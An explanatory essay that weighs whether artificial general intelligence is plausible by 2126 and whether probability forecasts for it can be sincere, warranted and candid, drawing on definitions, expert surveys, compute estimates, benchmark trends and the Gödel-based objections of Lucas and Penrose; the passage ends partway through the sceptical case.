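# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Is Plausible Within a Century, and Whether Probability Estimates for It Can Be Honest

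## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with the breadth of ability of a human mind, unlike a program that only plays chess. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build one within the next hundred years, and about whether anyone can honestly put a probability on it. Survey teams and forecasting platforms regularly publish such probabilities. Critics answer that readers learn very little from them because AGI is a "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for an event that surprises those who experience it, has extreme impact and looks predictable only afterwards.

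People disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they define the term differently. Two people who agree on every fact about today's systems can still give dates decades apart, because one means a program that does office work well and the other means a machine that can replace every plumber at a lower cost.

### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation that needs it. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives this history. These pioneers were concerned with generality, which is different from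 a high level of skill. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Recent usage often blurs the two ideas, and many people now use AGI to mean something well above human level.

From here on, "AGI" without a qualifier means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. The definition requires both breadth ("nearly all") and a level of ability ("skilled humans"), and it excludes manual work.

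Published definitions of AGI disagree about whether it must be able to do manual work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and deliberately excludes motor skills and touch, in order to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Under an earlier DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", physical ability makes a system more general but is not required, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026) sets "physical AGI" as the goal, which requires reliable action in the physical world as well as understanding and reasoning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition restricted to cognitive tasks is not general, since it excludes abilities such as locomotion.

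The objection is fair as a point about the word "general", but it has less force as a point about what matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that an AI system could be a national security concern and still fail to qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. Requiring physical work as well as intellectual work adds a condition, so AGI under that definition cannot arrive earlier than AGI defined by intellectual work alone, and it may arrive much later.

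Definitions also use different human benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts and top-ranked forecasters, sets a much higher standard. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. A system could outperform the median secondary-school graduate years before it met that standard. It could also do well on most of a test and fail badly on the rest. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 on ten equally weighted abilities in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics, zero for storing new long-term memories, and 57 percent overall.

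Definitions of AGI also differ in what they count as an achievement. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, distinguishes definitions based on performance on tasks, replacement of paid labour, a place on a ladder of capabilities, a profile on psychological tests, and speed in learning new skills. The paper tests one claim against each type, namely that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It finds that the claim holds only under the performance-based definitions. Under the labour-based ones, the claim can't be settled without evidence that machines are replacing workers, and under the rest it fails.

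Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now dated. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how well systems learn new skills. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a later, different version of the test with the organisers' standard set-up, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The organisers nonetheless caution against treating even near-perfect scores as proof of AGI.

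Companies have also written their own definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares Google's definition, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", with OpenAI's, which is based on economically valuable work. It also cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the term to $100 billion in profit. Whether a system meets a profit test depends on prices and competitors as well as on what the system can do.

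### Feasibility, adoption and cost

A machine can exist for years before it changes much. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and when it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though software spreads faster than wiring. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may therefore both be right.

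The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask about the existence of a capability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines their central term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked respondents to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

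The same surveys included a similar question about the full automation of labour. This milestone is reached when people could build machines to do each occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, even if nobody has built or bought them. The two milestones look nearly identical, yet the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One of their guesses is that people picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

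Both are stricter than AGI as defined above, since they cover every task or every job and require the machine to be cheaper. They are also stricter than HLMI as Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it in an earlier survey, which was a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Specialists have confused the two definitions of HLMI. Sarma and colleagues quote Müller and Bostrom's wording while discussing results that Grace and colleagues obtained with their own.

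The definitions also differ on cost. HLMI must cost less than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute allows a running cost of up to five times that of equivalent human labour, but requires that the system be on sale. (Strictly, its panellists forecast whether most of them will come to agree that such a system exists.) A machine that did everything a lawyer does at a thousand times a lawyer's fee would be a historic advance, but it would not meet either definition.

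### The century, and how strong the claim is

A century from now is 2126, but many published questions stop at 2100, leaving out the last 26 years. Those years can change the answer. The survey median for full automation is 2116, so under that forecast it is less likely than not by 2100 but more likely than not by 2126.

People often confuse three claims about AGI that differ greatly in strength. AGI is possible in principle if no law of nature or logic forbids it. It is plausible within a century if present knowledge leaves open at least one route to it that people could finish by 2126. It is probable by a given date if it is more likely than not to exist by then. Anything probable by 2126 is also plausible within the century, and anything plausible is possible, but the reverse does not follow. For example, a crewed voyage to another star breaks no law of physics, but hardly anyone expects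 one by 2126. Similarly, someone can think AGI is plausible within the century and give it only a one in ten chance.

The probability that AGI arrives by a given date stays the same or rises as the date moves later. A forecaster can therefore consistently give 10 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2126, and a headline that reports either number without its year is incomplete.

### Two meanings of probability

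Probability can mean a frequency. A fair die has a one-in-six probability of showing a six because about a sixth of a large number of throws come up six. Probability can also mean a credence, a person's degree of belief in a statement. Someone can be 80 percent sure that a friend will come to dinner tonight, even though the evening happens only once and there is no frequency to count.

A credence has a definite meaning when it is understood as a willingness to bet. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* describes 50 percent confidence that a coin shows heads as a willingness to bet on heads at one-to-one odds or better. More generally, a credence of *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so the host who is 80 percent sure of the guest should be willing to risk four dollars to win one.

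The published percentages are credences, or degrees of belief, because nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often AGI arrives. Frequencies can still inform them, such as the share of earlier technologies that arrived within some number of years, but forecasters have to judge which earlier technologies resemble AGI.

A separate distinction is between uncertainty that comes from chance and uncertainty that comes from ignorance. The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates it in Scientific American with a coin. Before the toss, people happily put heads at 50–50 because the chance event is still to come. Spiegelhalter then tosses the coin, peeks and covers it. Most people, after some hesitation, repeat "50–50", although the result is now fixed and they just don't know it. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking called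 probability "Janus-faced" for this reason.

AGI involves both kinds of uncertainty. How hard it is to build is already a fact of some kind, though an unknown one, like the covered coin. Whether a war or a financial crash interrupts the work is more like a toss that hasn't happened yet. Grace and colleagues removed part of this second uncertainty from their HLMI question by telling respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Their 2047 forecast assumes no such disruption, so the actual chance of HLMI by that year should be somewhat lower.

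### Three senses of an honest estimate

People who call a probability for AGI dishonest may mean that it is not sincere (the forecaster does not believe it), not warranted (neither evidence nor a track record supports it), or not candid (it suggests more knowledge than there is).

The same probability estimate can have stronger or weaker evidence behind it. FlowingData's *Probability does not exist*, a post about Spiegelhalter's argument, compares a coin that is carefully inspected and then bounces chaotically off a hard surface with one that a shady character produces and flips with a few lazy turns. A bystander may sincerely say 50–50 both times, but has much better grounds in the first case. Sarma and colleagues question AI researchers' grounds for predicting AGI, because the researchers know the technology but "necessarily lack track records on AGI prediction specifically". They offer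 no definitive timeline of their own because such precision, they write, "would be misleading".

An estimate can be honest in one of these senses but not in another. An enthusiast with no evidence can be sincere. A chief executive who quotes a respectable survey median while privately expecting something else offers a warranted number insincerely. A careful modeller who believes the result and has reasons for it can still lack candour, for example by printing "37.4 percent by 2041" when modest changes to the assumptions would move the answer by twenty percentage points.

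Refusing to give a probability raises the same questions. Someone who says no probability is possible, but plans a career or a budget as though AGI were a remote prospect, seems to have a credence and to be withholding it. The black swan objection is mostly that nothing could justify forecasters' numbers, even if forecasters honestly believe them.

### The positions

Five answers to the double question recur.

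- AGI is plausible within a century and a forecaster can give a number for it, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do, with a median of 80 percent before 2100.
- AGI is plausible but nobody can give a number; the essay *AGI as a black swan event* comes near this when it argues that, if AGI is a black swan, its date could be "very difficult or even impossible to predict".
- The evidence supports a range but no single number, a view close to the advice of Sarma and colleagues that planners prepare for a spread of scenarios and not optimise around a point estimate.
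- AGI is not achievable, either because no machine can have general intelligence or because the obstacles will outlast the century.
- AGI is already here, as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

If the last of these is right, there is nothing left to forecast, so it matters what its holders mean by AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said of AGI that month, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes these remarks as a sign that the term now serves marketing.

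Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it works faster than Goertzel could alone but lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are talking about breadth, Goertzel about originality, and Bach about efficient learning, so all of them could be right about the same machine. The definition adopted here requires skilled performance across nearly all intellectual work, so breadth alone is not enough.

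## The case that AGI can be built within a century

People who think AGI is plausible by 2126 argue from the human brain, which already has the kind of intelligence AGI would need, and from the recent progress of AI systems. The brain is good evidence that such a machine is possible but poor evidence about when anyone will build it. Recent progress bears on the timing, but most of it has been in programming and mathematics, which are a small part of intellectual work.

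### The brain as an existence proof

The shortest argument has two premises: the human brain is a physical system, and it produces general intelligence. If both are true, no law of nature forbids a physical system with general intelligence, because the brain already is one, and it runs on about 20 watts.

The argument from brains to machines also assumes that people could artificially reproduce whatever in the brain matters for intelligence. Anyone who denies this has to identify something in living tissue that is essential to intelligence and that no engineer could copy or imitate. Philosophers and physicists have proposed several candidates, but none is widely accepted.

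The existence of brains is a reason not to put the probability of AGI at zero, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2 percent and 90, because it doesn't indicate how long AGI would take to build. Birds were proof throughout human history that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and that proof was the same in 1500, four centuries before the aeroplane, as it was in 1900, three years before it.

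### Emulating the brain, or repeating evolution

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to get from possibility to a forecast. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, but its reasoning starts from the claim that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", where AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers gives two arguments for that claim. The emulation argument runs as follows:

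1. The brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, meaning that they will simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. An emulation of that kind would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers argues that a brain emulation would be AI because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, leaving aside whether the emulation would understand or feel anything. His reasoning also applies to AGI, which is defined here by performance. But AGI requires more ability. An emulation of one average brain would meet Chalmers's standard for AI, while AGI would take emulations of skilled people from many fields.

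Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection to the claim that the brain is a machine is that some nonphysical process directs it. He is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. Some critics hold that the brain is physical but does not work like a computer. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a computer either, and could use the same physical processes as the brain.

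The weak point is the claim that people will be able to emulate the brain before long. Chalmers supports it by saying that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. Some philosophers reject the claim about microphysics. Even if it is right, it is about what could be done with unlimited computing power, and people in 2126 will have a limited amount. They would have to simulate the brain more coarsely, which requires knowing which details they can leave out.

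The evolution argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers concedes that an opponent could say that evolution was lucky or that its history is too complex to repeat, and he tightens the premise to "mechanically and nonmiraculously" produced intelligence.

That wording leaves open how much luck evolution needed. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, because the other planets would have no observers. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it is little evidence of how hard that was. Engineers do have the advantage of a finished example to study, which evolution lacked.

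Neither argument shows that AGI will arrive within a hundred years, because Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means "within centuries". Both conclusions could be true even if AGI arrived in 2300. Chalmers separately gave a credence of somewhat more than one-half to human-level AI before 2100, and would have been surprised to see it within three decades of writing. That credence is a judgement about the field, and Chalmers doesn't derive it from the emulation or evolution argument. Chalmers also warned that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, which nobody had come close to doing. Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI by writing the program by hand, but considered machine learning, the method behind today's systems, a possible route.

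The forecast applies only "absent defeaters", and Chalmers limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. If the term covered anything that stopped AI from arriving, the forecast could never be wrong. A failure to find the right algorithm is not a defeater, so it would count against the forecast. Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurred in places. If AGI needed more electricity than anyone was willing to generate, one could call that a defeater or a lack of capacity.

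A real-world forecast has to include the defeaters. If someone gives AGI an 80 percent chance without defeaters, and puts the chance of a war or ban that lasts the rest of the century at 25 percent, their overall forecast for AGI should be 60 percent.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, argues for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. It lists factors that could speed up the work, including better hardware and algorithms, larger datasets and commercial incentives. The factors that could slow it down are an end to the steady improvement of computer chips, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and disinclination to build AI. Chalmers had set aside the last two as "defeaters", but Muehlhauser and Salamon count them as reasons for delay. The list is enough to show that AGI before 2100 is plausible, but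 not how probable it is, because the factors are not weighted.

### How much computation a brain needs

Another argument compares brains with computers. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how powerful a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does, and consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second.

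The main estimate in Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) builds up from the brain's parts. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computation needed to model whether each neuron fires is in the same range. The brain also learns and has slower forms of chemical signalling, but Carlsmith's best guess is that these don't add enough to change the total.

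Carlsmith checked the range against other methods. Scaling up from programs that classify images, a task roughly like part of what the visual cortex does, gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though Carlsmith trusts those figures less. A rough physical ceiling is about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second, the most an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

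Those two figures differ by a factor of a million, but the hardware of 2020 already covered much of that range. A single V100, a chip that then cost about $10,000, could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them could reach the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, did 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the top of the main range. Hardware would have been a serious obstacle only if the requirement were near 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would take about 2,500 Fugakus.

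Training a system, however, takes much more computation than running it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about 5 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for seventy years would play about 255,000. A fairer comparison is between a training run and everything a brain computes while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the total is about 10²⁴ operations, or 10²² to 10²⁶ across Carlsmith's main range. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold, meant to catch the largest models of the day, is ten times the central figure for a human upbringing.

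This comparison suggests that computing power is no longer what is missing. But if training runs that use more computation than a human upbringing have not produced a system that learns as a person does, computing power alone was never enough. Brains may get more out of each operation, or evolution may have done much of the training before the child was born. Carlsmith says that creating the software could be extremely hard even with adequate hardware.

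Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), also assumes that a powerful enough computer could in principle do what a brain does, so its estimate can't persuade anyone who denies that. The report raises a difficulty for Chalmers's emulation route as well. Neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal, so they don't know which details an emulation could omit.

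### What AI systems could do by late 2026

The arguments so far would have been much the same in 2012. The evidence that has changed most since then is what machines can do.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a "time horizon". Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about six and a half months for its whole series of models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the longest horizon at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

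METR's time horizons for individual models are rough estimates. Its early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval was wide because the model had nearly exhausted the task suite, which had few long tasks. The trend across models is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more able people,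 a bias that remains untested.

In mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond matching skilled people. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and the company's model Claude had found together. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians used several checkers to confirm that the steps were valid. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

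These proofs are strong evidence that machines can do more than routine reasoning, but weaker evidence that they can work without people. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and moving to one where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

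Mathematics and programming also differ from most work in that a program can check the answers. Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when the attempts can be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

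METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These two tasks cover only a small part of human judgement, but AGI as defined here would have to do both well.

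### How much of the distance is left

Suppose that AGI needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, or, more demandingly, a forty-year career, about 80,000 hours. The share of the distance to AGI that a 27-hour horizon represents depends on what one counts and where one starts.

| What one counts | Goal: a working year | Goal: a career |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| Doublings, starting from one hour | 43% | 29% |
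| Doublings, starting from one minute | 63% | 48% |

Depending on the row, the same measurement yields anything from almost nothing to nearly two thirds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) helps somewhat in choosing between the rows. It re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to see how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere each doubling of human time adds a roughly equal amount. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings are a sensible unit for long tasks, but a count that starts from one minute includes nearly four doublings over which tasks got barely harder for AI.

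Even the right unit would measure progress only on METR's scale, and nobody knows whether progress on that scale leads to AGI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google report about the tasks their staff give AI in real work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours for an 80 percent success rate. By Naam's account, that was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

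Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation. A model's horizon at 80 percent success is always shorter than its horizon at 50 percent, so 26.7 hours at 80 percent looks high beside METR's direct measurement of up to 27 hours at 50 percent. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the workplace tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even a several-fold correction, though, would leave a large difference between tidy test problems and office work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) described AI as still failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects, though newer models may do better.

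The evidence can be said to cover a large part of the distance to AGI for well-specified problems with checkable answers, and perhaps all of it in some of mathematics. It supports no figure for work that depends on judgement or unwritten requirements. An overall figure would need weights for the two kinds of work and some measure of the unchecked kind, and no benchmark supplies either.

The pace of the trend matters less over a century than it might seem. Starting from 27-hour tasks, just over six more doublings would reach tasks that take a working year, and about eleven and a half would reach tasks that take a career. At one doubling every 3.6 months, career-length tasks would be less than four years away, but progress could slow to one doubling every eight and a half years and still reach them by 2126. A more serious doubt is whether progress on longer software tasks will supply whatever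 is missing, or whether that needs a new idea.

AI systems may help to find such an idea. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can do little to check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that fully automated AI research is nearer than Davidson had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it.

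### Who has to prove what

Many people reject these arguments without finding a fault in them, because the conclusion seems too strange to accept without overwhelming proof. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had the same first reaction and examined it in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Karnofsky estimated when AI could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, a capability close to AGI. He gave it a probability of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

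Karnofsky suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" usually mean that some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. For example, most start-ups do not become Google, so a founder who expects to build the next Google needs strong evidence. Applying this to AGI means finding the right simple view and seeing how much evidence it would take to overcome it.

One candidate for a low prior comes from the claim that this century is the most important in history. Karnofsky gave that claim a 15 to 30 percent chance, but a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 looks reasonable because there have been and will be a great many centuries. Karnofsky replies that this century is unusual in other ways, such as its economic growth and its closeness to the invention of computers, and arrives at a prior of about 1 in 1,000, which is still roughly a hundred times lower than the 15 to 30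 percent estimate. But AGI could arrive and matter less than Karnofsky expects, so a low prior for the most important century doesn't imply a low prior for AGI.

A second possible objection is that AGI might make the world economy grow by 100 percent a year, when it has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. Such a large change seems unlikely, and Karnofsky accepts this as a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive before 2036. Over a longer history, though, growth has mostly sped up, and one model that continues this older trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky thinks this is a reason not to dismiss the possibility, but warns against using the model as a forecast.

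A third way to set a starting probability uses only how long and how hard people have tried to build AI. Tom Davidson's estimate on that basis was 20 percent by 2100. Raising that to two thirds takes fairly modest evidence. In odds, 20 percent is 1 to 4 and two thirds is 2 to 1, so the evidence must be eight times as likely if AGI is coming by 2100 as if it is not. Starting from 1 in 1,000, it would have to be about 2,000 times as likely. People who argue over whether the evidence for AGI is "extraordinary" enough often disagree about the starting probability.

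Sceptics have a case for a low probability. They argue that the chance of so large an advance in any given decade is far below 1 percent, that today's systems lack abilities such as recognising what they don't know and setting out to learn it, and that rapid early progress is weak evidence of how much remains. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, was not completed until 1945. This precedent supports doubts about AGI within five years, but it barely changes the odds over a hundred, because a delay of the same length starting now would end in 2128.

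A steady 1 percent chance of AGI in each decade also adds up to almost 10 percent over a century. Someone who thinks the chance is the same in every decade, and puts the total by 2126 below 1 percent, must put it below about 0.1 percent per decade, even in decades when thousands of researchers and very large sums of money go into the attempt. The money by itself is weak evidence that AGI is feasible, because AI companies gain when investors believe AGI is near, and investors have financed bubbles before. But it does mean that people will try the available routes.

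A credence of 1 percent in AGI means odds of 99 to 1 against it. That is as strong a claim as a credence of 99 percent, and in that sense ruling AGI out takes as much evidence as predicting it. A decade without AGI would refute neither a forecast of 2 percent nor one of 0.002 percent. Some critics call the 2 percent forecast empty for this reason, but their objection gives no reason to prefer the lower number.

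A forecaster who confidently predicts AGI within a century has to show that at least one route will succeed and that no war or ban will stop the work. A sceptic who confidently rules it out has to show that machine learning, brain emulation and every other method people might invent in that time will fail, or that something will stop people from pursuing them.

AGI can be plausible within a century without being likely, but calling it plausible requires more than the absence of a disproof. The case for AGI is stronger than the case for a crewed voyage to another star because humans are a working example of general intelligence to study, the computing power probably exists, and machines already do some of the hardest parts of intellectual work. A sceptic can accept all of this and still think it improbable that anyone will develop what is missing by 2126.

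## The case that it cannot be built, or not within a century

Some sceptics think no computer could have general intelligence, or that nobody could ever find the program for it. Others think only that today's methods will fail, or that a war or a ban will stop the work. This section begins with attempted proofs of impossibility, because a valid one would outweigh any amount of progress on benchmarks.

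### Gödel's theorem

The oldest attempt uses mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of proof that a computer could follow, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from the axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove some truths of arithmetic. Any such system F has a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

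The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A computer that proves theorems behaves like a formal system, so there is some G that it cannot prove, yet a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable statement. Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas put the argument as a dialogue. Someone offers a model of the human mind, and Lucas asks whether it is consistent. He dismisses the model if they can't vouch for that. Otherwise, he asks whether it can prove its own G. If it can, it is inconsistent. If not, Lucas knows something that the model cannot prove.

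The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, the second being *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He imagines a mathematician who wonders whether some sound system F (one that proves only truths) contains all of the mathematician's methods of proof. The mathematician would then see a truth that F cannot prove, and would conclude, "I cannot be F after all" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports Penrose's general conclusion that mathematicians do not find truth by any method they could know to be sound.

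The standard answer is that the theorem gives people no advantage over the machine. It establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but nobody could check the consistency of a system as complicated as a mathematician's brain. Experts have also been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published axioms that seemed evident until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A person might therefore be equivalent to a machine whose G that person cannot recognise as true, or to an inconsistent machine, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

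Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some arithmetical truths are absolutely unprovable, by people as well as machines. He believed that the mind was superior, but did not think his incompleteness theorem alone established it. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) attributes the stronger claims to misinterpretations of the theorem.

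Even if Penrose were right about minds, AGI could still be possible. It has to match skilled people at intellectual work, and almost none of that work involves recognising the unprovable statement for one's own brain. The limit ought to show first in research mathematics, but AI systems have already helped to prove new theorems there. Penrose also conjectured that the brain exceeds ordinary computation through quantum processes. If so, Chalmers's reply applies, and engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

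### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith base their case on the limits of mathematical modelling. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), which preceded their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), sets out the core argument. They claim that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement such a model. They also claim that AGI would have to emulate human dialogue, and conclude that AGI is impossible.

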